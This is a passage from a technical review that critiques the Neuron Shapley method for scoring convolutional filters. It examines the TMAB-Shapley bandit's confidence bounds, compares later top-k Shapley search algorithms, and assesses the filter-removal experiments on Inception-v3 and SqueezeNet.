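The second term covers contributions that haven't shown up in the sample yet. In Inception-v3, truncation ends about 91% of the orders before they reach a given filter, so after ten orders there is a 40% chance that none has reached it. The filter's ten recorded contributions are then all zero, which makes the sample variance and the first term zero too. Without the second term, the interval would shrink to a single point at zero and the algorithm would drop the filter, even if it was the most important one in the network. The second term keeps the interval wide until the algorithm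 has enough samples to make such a run of zeros unlikely. It shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples, which is faster than the first term, so in most applications it soon becomes negligible.

Vahedifar and colleagues left it out and used the textbook half-width for a normal distribution, $z\hat\sigma_i/\sqrt{t_i}$, with $z$ set by the desired confidence. These intervals are far narrower, but they no longer protect against unlucky early samples. As written, the algorithm would drop a filter after a single measurement, when its estimated variance is still zero, so their code presumably requires a minimum number of samples.

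For filters, the second term remains significant because $R$ is so large compared with the scores. Ghorbani and Zou set $R = 1$ for every filter because removing one filter can't change accuracy by more than 100 percentage points. The average score in Inception-v3 is about 0.00004. With $\delta = 0.05$, $\ln(2/\delta)$ is 3.69 and the second term is about $8.6/t_i$. Reducing it to the tolerance of 0.0001 takes about 86,000 samples, even for a filter that has the same effect in every sample.

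Hoeffding's inequality, an older bound that ignores the variance, would require far more samples. It gives a half-width of $R\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2t_i)}$, so with the same settings it would need 184 million samples per filter. *Empirical Bernstein Stopping* (Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert, 2008) compares it with the Bernstein bound.

### The test on SqueezeNet

Ghorbani and Zou compared the bandit with plain Monte Carlo sampling on SqueezeNet, which has only 2,976 filters and so is small enough to run the plain version on. They ran both with a tolerance of 0.0001 and $\delta = 0.05$. Plain sampling took on the order of 100,000 samples per filter. The second term of the bound alone requires 86,000, and a standard deviation of only 0.0016 in a filter's contributions raises the requirement to 100,000.

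TMAB-Shapley needed fewer than 10,000 samples for most filters, and 8.7% as many as plain sampling on average. It saves samples because a filter at a distance $d$ from $\theta$ can leave the active set once its half-width has fallen to $d + \epsilon$, so the second term requires only about $8.6/(d + 0.0001)$ samples. That is about 1,700 at a distance of 0.005, rising to 86,000 at a distance of zero, the same as for plain sampling. The results fit this pattern, with a small group of filters near the $k$-th value taking a very large number of samples. One filter is always exactly at $\theta$, because its estimate defines $\theta$, and the algorithm can't finish until that filter's half-width is within the tolerance.

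The paper equates the 8.7% with about 11 times fewer forward passes. This overstates the reduction, because the bandit needs extra evaluations after skipped filters. If the active fraction averages $p = 8.7\%$ over a run as long as the plain one, the bandit needs at least 8.7% and at most $2p - p^2$, or 16.6%, of the evaluations that plain sampling needs, which is a reduction by a factor of between 6 and 11. The factor is close to 11 only if nearly all filters leave the active set at about the same time.

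The bandit's estimates agreed closely with those of plain sampling, even though the bandit doesn't try to measure low-scoring filters precisely. $R^2$, the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for, was 0.975, and the rank correlation was 0.988, where 1 means the order is identical. Ghorbani and Zou take this agreement as a sign that the Bernstein bound is pessimistic and that the estimates are much more accurate than their intervals suggest.

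Neither number measures how many of the top 100 filters the two methods had in common, which is what matters for a top-k search. A correlation over all 2,976 filters could stay high even if the two rankings differed considerably around the hundredth place. It is also unclear whether the plain version used truncation. A referee complained about this, but in the final text Ghorbani and Zou still present truncation as a further speed-up without saying which of the two runs used it. If both did, their agreement is not evidence about the bias truncation causes.

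### What the search guarantees

Suppose the algorithm has stopped and every filter's interval contains its true average. Then each selected filter has a true average of at least $\theta - \epsilon$, and each rejected filter has one of at most $\theta + \epsilon$. A rejected filter's true average can therefore exceed a selected filter's by at most $2\epsilon$, which is 0.0002. This guarantee would be useful, although 0.0002 is about five times the average score in Inception-v3. Both assumptions are doubtful for the published results.

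The algorithm's own stopping rule can't have ended the run on Inception-v3. Ghorbani and Zou report 3,000 orders with $\delta = 0.1$, which makes the second term alone 0.0023 for every filter. That is more than 50 times the average score and 23 times the tolerance. It would have taken 70,000 orders for the filter at $\theta$ to get within the tolerance.

In the released code, the script that computes the intervals, *cb_aggregate.py*, has no tolerance and places $\theta$ at the 101st largest estimate instead of the 100th. The filter at $\theta$ is always inside its own interval, so the active set can never be empty, and the script stops when one filter is left. Stopping this way after 3,000 orders would have required a gap of at least 0.0018 on either side of the 101st filter, which is hardly plausible with more than 17,000 filters and an average score of 0.00004. Ghorbani and Zou write that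 the run took 21 hours "to converge", but they probably ended it when the ranking looked stable or the time was up.

Even a complete run would not justify assuming that all the intervals hold, because the failure probability $\delta$ applies to one filter. If each of 17,216 intervals failed 10% of the time, about 1,700 would be wrong. In the same paper as the bound, Maurer and Pontil correct for this by multiplying the 2 in $\ln(2/\delta)$ by the number of averages to be covered. *The Simulator* (2017), a study of top-k searches, describes a stopping rule that includes such a correction for all arms.

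The algorithm also recomputes the intervals after every order and may act on any of them, so each interval has many chances to miss the true value. In *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 random walks with a true average of zero and compared them with a Hoeffding bound that each walk had at most a 5% chance of exceeding at any given step. About a quarter of the walks exceeded it at least once in the first 100,000 steps. Mnih and colleagues, whose paper Ghorbani and Zou cite for their bound, also correct for this repeated checking. When they search for the best of $M$ options over $N$ rounds, they divide $\delta$ by $MN$.

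The correction would have made the confidence intervals too wide here, even though their width depends on the failure probability only through a logarithm. Dividing 0.1 by 17,216 filters and 3,000 rounds raises $\ln(2/\delta)$ from 3.0 to 20.8, and the half-width after 3,000 orders from at least 0.0023 to at least 0.016. All the contributions recorded in an order add up to about 0.54, the difference between the network's accuracy of 74% and the truncation threshold of 20%. Unless many filters have negative scores, the hundredth-largest score can't be more than a hundredth of that, or 0.0054. With a half-width of 0.016, the algorithm could not have ruled out a single filter with a score near zero.

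There are smaller errors in the same direction. Maurer and Pontil's bound is one-sided, so an interval that extends both ways has twice the stated probability of failing. Removing a filter can raise accuracy as well as lower it, so contributions can range from −1 to 1 and $R$ should be 2. Finally, the interval is for the average of the recorded numbers, including the zeros from truncation, and that average differs slightly from the Shapley value.

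The value of $\delta$ is 0.05 in the main text (for the SqueezeNet test), 0.1 in the appendix (for both networks), and 0.2 in the released code. Going from 0.05 to 0.2 has a small effect, narrowing the intervals by less than 40%.

A NeurIPS referee asked Ghorbani and Zou for theoretical guarantees, noting that the paper had no regret bound and didn't show that the loop always ends. They replied, correctly, that existing bandit bounds could be adapted directly because the contributions lie between −1 and 1, but the published paper contains no such result. The printed algorithm does always end, because every round gives each active filter another sample and, with bounded contributions, every half-width eventually falls below the tolerance. The released code has no tolerance, so it isn't guaranteed to end.

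The ranking may still be right. For an ordinary filter, one whose removal changes the answer for a single image in the batch, the first term of the bound is about 0.0001 after 3,000 orders, and the second is more than twenty times as large. The second term is large because the bound allows for single removals that destroy the network, which for nearly all filters probably never happen. The actual sampling error is closer to the 0.00004 calculated in the previous section, so a filter with a score of 0.01 will not be confused with an ordinary one. But confidence in the top of the ranking has to come from this kind of estimate, not from the stopping rule.

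The guarantee would also have covered only which filters are in the top $k$, not their order. With $k = 100$, the search may stop measuring the highest filters early, but the removal experiments take the filters in order and report what happens after 10, 20 and 30. Ghorbani and Zou state that their results are robust to the choice of $k$ but give no comparison.

### What the run cost

Ghorbani and Zou computed the scores for Inception-v3 in 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each, or about 25,000 core-hours. Each machine worked on its own removal order, and a central process combined the results and sent out the new active set.

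They put the total at 45 million forward passes, each on a batch of 128 images, which doesn't fit their other numbers. An order with 1,500 removals needs at most 1,501 evaluations, however many filters it skips, so 3,000 orders need at most about 4.5 million. The lower figure also fits the running time better. It implies that each machine processed about 76 images a second, which is believable for 12 cores running Inception-v3, while 760 a second, the rate needed for 45 million evaluations, is not. The most likely explanation is an error in the exponent.

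The bandit can't have saved much computation on Inception-v3. If the hundredth-largest score is at most 0.0054, a filter with a score near zero can leave the active set only when the half-width of its confidence interval has fallen to 0.0055, and with $\delta = 0.1$ that takes more than 1,250 orders. Nearly all the filters must therefore have remained active for over 40% of the run, which limits the saving in samples to a factor of about 2.4. The saving was probably smaller, because the top few filters account for a large part of the total score and leave less for the hundredth. The tenfold saving on SqueezeNet came from a comparison in which plain sampling had to run for 100,000 orders. On Inception-v3, most of the saving came from truncation and the decision to stop after 3,000 orders.

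Running 100 machines in parallel delays the bandit further. In the released code, *cb_run.py* saves its results only after every tenth order. If the published run used the same setting, each machine completed about 30 orders and saved its results three times, so the central process had few results until the machines had completed about a thousand orders in total.

Ghorbani and Zou compare the computation this takes with that of neuron conductance, a method that scores filters from gradients. Conductance took 19 hours on the same machines and, by their count, 46 million gradient computations, so they describe the two methods as needing about the same amount of computation. The conductance count is hard to interpret because the other count appears to contain an error. A referee also told them that conductance can be computed much faster than they had done it, which would make the comparison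 of running times misleading.

Vahedifar and colleagues still say that the main practical limitation of their method is the computation needed to estimate the scores. They used a smaller network, ResNet-18, on a single graphics processor. Training and scoring together took 47 hours for a sequence of ten ImageNet tasks, compared with 38 hours for the closest competing method, which freezes parameters without scoring them.

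## Other algorithms for finding the highest Shapley values

Like TMAB-Shapley, several later algorithms search for the $k$ players with the highest Shapley values, but they choose their samples by other rules. Their inventors mostly wanted to explain predictions, so the players are usually a model's input features, such as a loan applicant's income and debts. The algorithms still work for any cooperative game. The papers that introduce them also define the task more carefully than *Neuron Shapley* does.

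### What counts as a correct answer

The algorithm takes a game with $n$ players and a number $k$, and must return a set $\hat K$ of $k$ players. The answer is correct if no other set of $k$ players has a larger sum of Shapley values. If two players tie for $k$-th place, an answer with either of them is therefore correct.

In *Identifying Top-k Players in Cooperative Games via Shapley Bandits*, Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier distinguish two versions of the task. In the fixed-budget version, the algorithm can evaluate $V$ a set number of times and should be right as often as possible. In the fixed-confidence version, the algorithm decides when to stop, and it must be right with probability at least $1-\delta$ while using as few evaluations as possible. Ghorbani and Zou designed TMAB-Shapley for the fixed-confidence version, but their run on Inception-v3 probably ended after a fixed number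 of orders, which would make it a fixed-budget run.

There are three common ways to score an answer, and *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* sets them side by side. Binary precision is 1 if the whole set is correct and 0 otherwise. Ratio precision is the fraction of the $k$ players that belong in the set. The inclusion-exclusion error, which comes from *SHAP@k*, is the smallest $\varepsilon \geq 0$ for which

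$$\phi_i \geq \phi_{(k)} - \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } i \in \hat K \qquad\text{and}\qquad \phi_j \leq \phi_{(k)} + \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } j \notin \hat K$$

where $\phi_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest Shapley value. It measures how far the worst mistake lies from the cutoff.

If the four filters of the previous section have true values of 0.0300 for D, 0.0083 for E, 0.0084 for F and 0.0012 for G, the correct answer for $k = 2$ is D and F. The answers "D and E" and "E and F" both have a binary precision of 0 and a ratio precision of one half. But "D and E" has an inclusion-exclusion error of 0.0001, because E and F are nearly equal, while "E and F" has an error of 0.0216, because it leaves out D, the most important filter.

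### Choosing the next sample

The simplest algorithm measures every player equally often and returns the $k$ highest estimates. Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that it finds the right set with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ after

$$\frac{4nr^2}{g^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

evaluations, where $r$ is the range of the contributions and $g$ is the gap between the $k$-th and the next Shapley value. Halving the gap makes the requirement four times as large. For 17,216 filters with $r = 1$, a gap of 0.0001 and $\delta = 0.1$, it comes to about 88 trillion evaluations. This is a worst-case figure, but it explains the interest in rules that sample mainly near the cutoff.

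Their own rule, Border Uncertainty Sampling (BUS), places a border halfway between the $k$-th and the $(k+1)$-th estimate. For each player, it multiplies the estimate's distance from the border by the number of samples so far, then samples the player with the smallest product. At the first update in the previous section's example, the estimates were 0.0300, 0.0088, 0.0083 and 0.0012, so the border was 0.00855. If the estimates stayed there, E and F would each get about 29 times as many samples as G and 86 times as many as D. BUS never drops a player permanently, because the other players' products grow as they are sampled, until the neglected player has the smallest one. It doesn't account for how noisy each player's contributions are, and it has no guarantee.

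Kolpaczki and colleagues compared BUS with uniform sampling and two existing bandit algorithms. Gap-based Exploration (Gap-E) favours players close to the cutoff and adds a bonus for players with few samples. Successive Accepts and Rejects (SAR) divides the budget into phases, and after each phase it accepts or rejects players whose place is already clear and stops measuring them. These decisions are final, whereas TMAB-Shapley can bring a filter back into the active set, as it did with G.

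BUS did best in two simulations. In the first, the players were up to 100 random number generators with average contributions spaced 0.006 apart, and $k$ was 10. BUS won by a visible margin, but the comparison with Gap-E wasn't quite fair. Gap-E must be given the problem's difficulty, a sum over the gaps, in advance. Kolpaczki and colleagues set it to 10,000, but it is about 88,000 for 100 players with this spacing, so the bonus for exploring was about three times what the formula prescribes. The second simulation used cooperative games of up to 50 players, each a sum of simpler games in which a coalition earns something only if it includes every member of a certain group. BUS's advantage was smaller there, and uniform sampling wasn't much worse.

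*SHAP@k* deals with the fixed-confidence version. Researchers at the bank JPMorgan Chase developed it, motivated by a US law that requires lenders to give reasons for rejecting an application. Lenders usually list up to four reasons, so $k$ is 4. The algorithm separates the players with the $k$ highest estimates from the rest. It then picks the player in the top group whose confidence interval reaches lowest and the player outside it whose interval reaches highest, because these two are the most likely to be in the wrong group. It measures both again and repeats the process until the outside player's upper limit exceeds the top-group player's lower limit by no more than $\varepsilon$.

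This stopping rule avoids a weakness of the printed TMAB-Shapley algorithm, which keeps the filter that defines the cutoff active until its interval is tiny. Suppose the estimates were 0.030, 0.020, 0.005 and 0.001, again with $k = 2$. Once the half-widths reach 0.0075, which takes about 1,000 samples with the Bernstein formula, the intervals of the second and third filters no longer overlap and *SHAP@k* stops. TMAB-Shapley would keep sampling the second filter until its half-width reached 0.0001, for a total of about 86,000 samples.

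*SHAP@k* guarantees a probably approximately correct (PAC) answer, meaning that the answer's inclusion-exclusion error is at most $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. To cover all the intervals at once, it divides $\delta$ by the number of players, which Ghorbani and Zou did not do. But it doesn't correct for checking the intervals after every round, and it assumes that the estimates follow a normal distribution. This approximation is least reliable far out in the tail, which is where the experiments use it, with a $\delta$ of one in a million.

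In tests on four sets of credit data with 11 to 61 features, the method needed 15 to 40 times fewer evaluations than a baseline that samples until every interval is narrow. With 61 features, the average number of evaluations fell from about 2.1 million to 52,000. The 2023 preprint of *SHAP@k* reported only 3 to 14 times fewer on the same data with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Most of the difference comes from the baseline, which needs 4.6 to 10 times as many evaluations in the published version. That version doesn't explain the change, so the speed-up is hard to interpret.

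The published version can also rank the top $k$. Once it has found the set, it compares neighbours in the ranking and measures only those whose intervals still overlap too much. Finding and ranking the set took between 1.2 and 2.2 times as many evaluations as only finding it. The extra evaluations would be worthwhile for filters, because the removal experiments also depend on the order.

### Measuring two players against the same coalition

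The rules so far differ in which player they measure next. *Antithetic Sampling* instead changes which coalition the algorithm measures a player against. It starts from the fact that a top-$k$ search only has to decide which of two players has the higher value, so the ranking is still right if both estimates are too high by the same amount.

Suppose player $i$ has a higher Shapley value than player $j$, and the algorithm has measured both in $M$ rounds. The probability that it ranks them the wrong way round is approximately

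$$\Pr(\hat\phi_i \leq \hat\phi_j) \approx \Phi\left(-\sqrt{M}\,\frac{\phi_i - \phi_j}{\sigma_{ij}}\right), \qquad \sigma_{ij}^2 = \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{ij}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$ are the variances of the two players' contributions, and $\mathrm{Cov}_{ij}$ is their covariance, which is positive if the contributions tend to be high in the same rounds. The usual measure of accuracy, the mean squared error of the estimates, depends only on the variances. The covariance affects only the ranking, and the algorithm can influence it by how it chooses coalitions.

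For example, suppose that half of all coalitions are working networks, and that removing filter X from a working network lowers accuracy by 0.10 while removing filter Y lowers it by 0.08. Removing either filter from a failed network has no effect, so their Shapley values are 0.05 and 0.04. In each round, the algorithm measures each filter once, using either a separate random coalition for each filter or the same one for both.

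| Which networks work | X | Y | Difference | Probability, separate coalitions | Probability, same coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Only X's | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Only Y's | 0 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The difference averages 0.01 either way, but its variance is 0.0041 with separate coalitions and 0.0001 with shared ones, so separate sampling needs 41 times as many rounds to be equally sure of the order. After 100 rounds, separate sampling still has about a 6% chance of putting Y first. With shared coalitions, Y can never come first, and the two can tie only if none of the 100 networks works.

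Comparable Marginal Contributions Sampling (CMCS) puts this into practice. In each round it picks a size from 0 to $n$ at random and then a random coalition $S$ of that size. It evaluates $V(S)$ once, then evaluates every coalition that differs from $S$ by adding or removing one player. These $n+1$ evaluations give one marginal contribution, $V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S \setminus \{i\})$, for each of the $n$ players. *Antithetic Sampling* proves that the expected value of a player's contribution is its Shapley value.

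Removal orders are about as efficient, but they measure every filter against a different coalition. For redundant filters, this gives a noisier comparison than sampling each filter separately. In the three-filter network from the first section, A and B can replace each other, so in any order one of them gets 0.6 and the other 0. The variance of their difference is 0.36, compared with 0.18 for separately sampled coalitions and 0.12 for CMCS.

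Sharing coalitions doesn't help in every game. *Antithetic Sampling* conjectures that the covariance is usually positive, but proves it only for an artificial game in which only the full set of players earns anything. A filter that matters only in a nearly intact network and a backup filter that matters only in a damaged one would have a negative covariance, so separate coalitions would be better for that pair.

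Two variants of CMCS also choose which players to measure, after a warm-up that measures every player. Greedy CMCS estimates the probability that each pair of players, one inside the current top $k$ and one outside, is in the wrong order. It selects pairs at random, always including the one with the highest probability and never the one with the lowest, and measures all the players in the selected pairs against one coalition. CMCS@K measures only the two players chosen by the rule from *SHAP@k*, but measures both against the same coalition.

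### Tests on small games

The experiments in *Antithetic Sampling* use games of 10 to 20 players, few enough that every Shapley value can be calculated exactly and compared with the estimates. In some games the players are the columns of a data set, and a coalition's value is the performance of a random forest trained on only those columns. In others the players are parts of a single input, and the value is a trained model's prediction when average values replace the missing parts.

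One experiment added the ideas one at a time. The error fell when all players' coalitions had the same size, and fell again when all players shared the same coalition. The largest improvement came from evaluating $V(S)$ once instead of once per player, which nearly halves the computation. Neuron Shapley's removal orders already have this advantage. Greedy selection halved the error again at larger budgets.

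The comparison with removal orders is more informative for filters. The two methods obtain almost the same number of contributions per evaluation, and their mean squared errors were nearly equal, as the theory predicts. But CMCS had a clearly lower inclusion-exclusion error, probably because of the shared coalitions.

The best method for estimating all the values wasn't always the best for finding the top $k$. The strongest competitors were KernelSHAP, which fits a weighted regression to the values of random coalitions, and Stratified SVARM, which averages coalition values instead of marginal contributions. These two did best at estimating all the values and also did well at finding the top $k$, but whichever was better at one task was worse at the other. The CMCS variants were well behind them at estimating all the values but nearly as good at finding the top $k$. Greedy CMCS had its clearest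 advantage when $k$ was about half the number of players. For small $k$ it was about equal to KernelSHAP, and $k$ is very small when the goal is to find the top 100 of 17,216 filters.

A final test measured how many evaluations each method needed to stop with a PAC guarantee, for $k = 5$, $\varepsilon = 0.0005$ and $\delta = 0.01$. The table shows five of the ten games and the number of coalitions in each.

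| Game | Players | Coalitions | *SHAP@k* | CMCS | CMCS@K | Greedy CMCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 1,048,576 | 21,939 | 56,738 | 16,437 | 22,327 |
| Bank marketing | 16 | 65,536 | 15,124 | 39,144 | 12,000 | 16,260 |
| Adult income | 14 | 16,384 | 38,998 | 137,861 | 30,995 | 39,071 |
| Wine | 13 | 8,192 | 34,953 | 120,859 | 29,913 | 34,265 |
| Film review sentiment | 14 | 16,384 | 626,346 | 3,351,274 | 568,261 | 447,252 |

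CMCS@K was the best in nine of the ten games. But in six of them, including the last three in the table, even the best method used more evaluations than an exact calculation, which evaluates every coalition once. The same happened with the smallest data set in *SHAP@k*, which has 11 features and therefore 2,048 coalitions. The method used 4,328 evaluations on average. These tests compare the sampling rules with each other, but they give little evidence about games too large for exact calculation.

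Sharing coalitions also helped less than one might expect. CMCS@K needed between 9% and 25% fewer evaluations than SHAP@k. Measuring two players against one coalition takes three evaluations instead of four, so reusing the coalition's value could alone explain a saving of 25%. The stopping rule probably limits the benefit, because it compares the two players' separate intervals, which don't get narrower when the estimates rise and fall together. A rule based on the variance of the difference between the estimates could stop earlier.

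### What would carry over to 17,216 filters

None of these studies tested its algorithm on anything close to the size of Inception-v3. The largest game had 100 players, and their contributions were simulated random numbers.

The most immediate obstacle is that all these methods draw the size of the coalition uniformly. Inception-v3 fails once about 1,500 random filters are missing, so about 91% of the coalitions would be failed networks. Truncation helps here too, because the algorithm can record a zero without a second evaluation if $V(S)$ is below the threshold. But BUS and *SHAP@k* draw a new coalition for each player and would still need about 12 evaluations for every measurement in a working network. A removal order needs only about one, because it passes through the working networks first and then records the remaining zeros without evaluating the network again.

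The zeros would also mislead a search that relies on normal confidence intervals. The tests of *SHAP@k* and CMCS@K in *Antithetic Sampling* began with 30 samples per player. With 30 random coalitions each, about 6% of the filters, or 1,100, would never be tested in a working network. Their estimates and variances would be zero, so their intervals would have no width and the search would have no reason to sample them again. On average, two of the 30 most important filters would be among them. The search would avoid both problems if it drew only coalitions with fewer than 1,500 filters missing and multiplied the average by 0.09 to get the Shapley value.

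CMCS would adapt more easily. When its coalition is a failed network, one evaluation is enough to record a zero for every filter. A round takes 17,217 evaluations when the network works, but that happens in only 9% of rounds, so the average is about 1,500, the same as for a truncated removal order.

For the same amount of computation, CMCS should compare important filters more accurately. It tests all the filters on every working network, so none scores higher just because it was measured more often, as can happen with removal orders. The example of X and Y applies directly, since the ratio of 41 between the variances is the same whether half of the coalitions work or only 9% do. Real filters would benefit less, because their effects also vary from one working network to another and needn't vary together.

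The selection rules look less useful at this size. With $k = 100$, Greedy CMCS would consider 1.7 million pairs, and each filter outside the top 100 would belong to 100 of them. If each pair had only a 1% chance of being selected, 63% of the filters would still be measured in every round. BUS and CMCS@K instead choose only one or two players at a time and use the result to choose the next, so their work is hard to spread over 100 machines.

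### Bandits without Shapley values

A bandit can also estimate the effects of removing single units, without averaging over coalitions. *Structured Neuron Pruning in Deep Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ameen and Vadera, 2026) uses this approach to find neurons that can be removed safely. Each arm is one neuron in a chosen layer. To pull an arm, the algorithm computes the loss on a small batch of data with the network intact and with that neuron's output set to zero, then restores the neuron. The reward is high if the loss falls or hardly rises, and zero if it rises by more than a set tolerance. When the budget runs out, the algorithm permanently deletes the neurons with the highest average rewards.

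This estimates the equivalent of a filter's leave-one-out score. It takes far less computation than a Shapley value. Testing each of Inception-v3's filters once on one batch would take 17,217 evaluations, compared with up to 4.5 million for the Shapley run. But like any leave-one-out score, it makes redundant neurons look safe to delete.

In the reported tests this did no visible harm. Ameen and Vadera deleted half of the 4,096 neurons in a layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 56% to 58%. Deleting the neurons with the smallest weights instead lowered accuracy to 53% in one layer and 55% in another. They did not compare their method with deleting neurons at random or with testing every neuron equally often, so it isn't clear how much the bandit contributed. They tried several bandit rules, and on five of the networks all of them gave the same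 accuracy. They usually allowed about twice as many tests as there were neurons in the layer. Most of the rules start by testing every neuron once, which leaves about one more test per neuron for the bandit to allocate.

The method can't be reversed to find critical filters, because the reward has a floor of zero. A neuron whose removal does slightly more damage than the tolerance allows gets the same reward as one whose removal destroys the network.

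## What happens when the top filters are removed

The most direct test of the ranking is to remove the top filters and measure how much accuracy the network loses. Ghorbani and Zou split ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in half, computed scores for Inception-v3's filters on one half and measured the loss on the other. Some filters rank highly partly because they happened to matter for the images used to compute the scores, so testing on those same images would overstate the loss. Both halves come from the same collection, however, so the result may not hold for other kinds of photographs.

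They removed the filters in order of score, without retraining the network:

| Filters removed | Accuracy | Share of the previous row's accuracy that is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | |
| 10 | 38% | 51% |
| 20 | 8% | 21% |
| 30 | chance (0.1%) | about 1% |

Removing each group of ten filters eliminates a larger proportion of the remaining accuracy than removing the group before it, even though the later filters have lower scores. If every group had halved the accuracy, as the first roughly did, about 20% would have been left after 20 removals and 10% after 30. Losing the first ten or twenty filters evidently makes the network more sensitive to losing the next ones, an effect that separate scores for each filter can't predict.

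Removing 20 filters at random leaves the accuracy unchanged, and breaking the network takes about 1,700 random removals. Removing the top 30 filters, which are 0.17% of the total, is enough to break it, so choosing filters by score reduces the number needed by a factor of more than 50.

The starting accuracy of 74% is lower than it should be. Ghorbani and Zou give 78.1% as the model's reported accuracy, and Alemi (2016), in *Improving Inception and Image Classification in TensorFlow*, gives 78.0% for the version that Google released. Ghorbani and Zou don't explain the gap. It is too large to come from testing on only half of the images, since an accuracy measured on 25,000 images has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Image preparation may be the cause. Alemi's figure is for a single crop of each photograph, whereas Ghorbani and Zou, in the instructions for their released code,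 tell users to resize the images to 299 by 299 pixels and don't mention cropping. Squeezing a whole photograph into a square distorts it and makes the main object smaller. Whatever the cause, it affects the network both before and after the removals, so it probably has little to do with the collapse.

### Where the top filters are

Inception-v3 begins with five convolutional layers, one after another. Eleven blocks follow, each of which sends its input through three or four parallel branches and joins the resulting channels at the end. The released file that defines the network, *inception.py*, gives the width of every layer, and the widths add up to exactly 17,216 filters:

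| Part of the network | Filters | Share of all filters | Expected number among 20 random filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 400 | 2.3% | 0.5 |
| Blocks 1 to 3 | 1,456 | 8.5% | 1.7 |
| Blocks 4 to 8 | 7,552 | 43.9% | 8.8 |
| Blocks 9 to 11 | 7,808 | 45.4% | 9.1 |

Ghorbani and Zou counted how many of the 100 highest-scoring filters are in each layer and found that more of them tend to be in the early layers. If a filter's score were unrelated to its layer, about two of the top 100 would be in the first five layers and 45 in the last three blocks. They consider the result consistent with the view that early layers learn general features, which the network needs for every class, while deeper layers learn features specific to certain classes.

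An early filter could also score highly because its layer is narrow, even if it detects nothing special. Each filter in the first layer produces one of only 32 channels, and the network computes everything else from those 32. The last block passes on 2,048 channels, so a filter there usually supplies less than 0.05% of what the final layer receives. The two explanations are compatible, and the count of filters per layer doesn't distinguish between them.

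The narrow layers also make the 30-filter result less surprising. If you removed all 32 filters of the first layer, the second layer would receive only constants, so the network would give every image the same answer and accuracy would fall to chance. Those 32 filters are 0.19% of the network's filters, only two more than the 30 removed using the Shapley ranking, and you can find them without computing any scores. The same is true of the second layer, which also has 32 filters. Any network with a layer this narrow must have a critical set of 32 or fewer filters. The results for 10 and 20 filters are more informative, because removing that many from one of these layers leaves part of the layer working.

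### The missing control

A random set of 20 filters is a poor comparison for a ranking that favours early layers, because most filters are in wide, late layers. On average, about 18 of the 20 random filters come from the last eight blocks, and there is a 62% chance that none comes from the first five layers. The random removals therefore mainly show that the network can do without a few filters from its late layers.

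A fairer control would pick a random substitute from the same layer for each top filter, then remove all the substitutes and compare the accuracy. If the top 30 included six filters from the first layer, for example, the substitute set would contain six of the other 26. If the network stayed accurate without the substitutes, that would show that the ranking picks out unusual filters within each layer. If accuracy collapsed, the ranking would mainly have found the layers where any loss is harmful. The true result is probably somewhere in between. Testing 100 substitute sets at each of the three sizes, on all 25,000 test images, would take 7.5 million image evaluations, about 1% of the number used to compute the scores.

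No later study seems to have run this test on Neuron Shapley's ranking. Research on other networks suggests that the effect depends on both the layer and the filters removed. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) reviews earlier ablation experiments. In one, on the image classifier VGG-19, some layers were much more sensitive than others to losing a given fraction of their filters. In another, removing filters from deep layers had little overall effect, but in shallow layers, removing filters that respond to edges of a particular orientation did more damage than removing others.

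*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) compared erasing a single unit with erasing a random mixture of units from the same layer. It did not compare high-scoring filters with random ones. The mixtures came from a random rotation of the layer's units, which gives an equal number of new directions, each combining all the original units. Units were clearly more important than mixtures for accuracy on individual classes, but the difference was small for overall accuracy. A typical unit is therefore about as important to overall accuracy as a random mixture, though a few units could still be exceptional, since an average over units would hide them.

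### What the top filters respond to

Ghorbani and Zou also looked at what the critical filters detect. For the highest-scoring filter in each of seven layers, they collected the five validation images that give the filter its highest output and the five that give it the lowest. For the same filters, they generated images with Deep Dream, which starts from a random image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the filter's output as high or as low as possible, while slightly shifting and blurring the image.

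The filters in earlier layers seem to respond to colour and texture, such as white versus black or vertical stripes versus smooth surfaces. Those in later layers seem to respond to more abstract patterns, such as how colourful or crowded an image is. In SqueezeNet, which classifies faces by gender, the top filter of each layer seems to respond to features such as skin colour, background colour, the angle of the face or the amount of hair.

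The network doesn't treat the two ends of a filter's scale equally, though labels such as "white versus black" make them look equally important. The lowest outputs in the pictures are negative, so they must be values from before the activation function, which is also where *inception.py* records a filter's output. The activation function turns every negative value into zero. If white gives the filter a positive output and black a negative one, the next layer receives a value for how white an area is, but it receives the same zero for black as for a grey with a mildly negative output.

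The labels are Ghorbani and Zou's own reading of the pictures. They didn't check, for instance, whether the "crowdedness" filter's output rises with the number of objects in an image. They also didn't show low-scoring filters for comparison, so we don't know whether high-scoring filters are any easier to interpret. Because they chose one filter per layer, the seven may not all be among the 30 whose removal destroys the network.

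### Training with dropout

Dropout is a common technique for trying to prevent a network from depending on a few filters. It switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so the network can't rely on any particular one. Most convolutional networks don't use it in their convolutional layers. By default, Inception-v3 as defined in *inception.py* applies dropout only to the 2,048 values that reach the final layer, switching off a random fifth of them. This may be another reason why relatively few of the top filters are in the last block, which produces those values.

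Ghorbani and Zou tested the idea on SqueezeNet. They trained a second copy on the same faces with dropout, switching off each filter with a probability of one half during training, and computed its Shapley values. The dropout network was 95.0% accurate, compared with 98.0% for the original, so it made two and a half times as many errors. Its Shapley values were more concentrated around zero.

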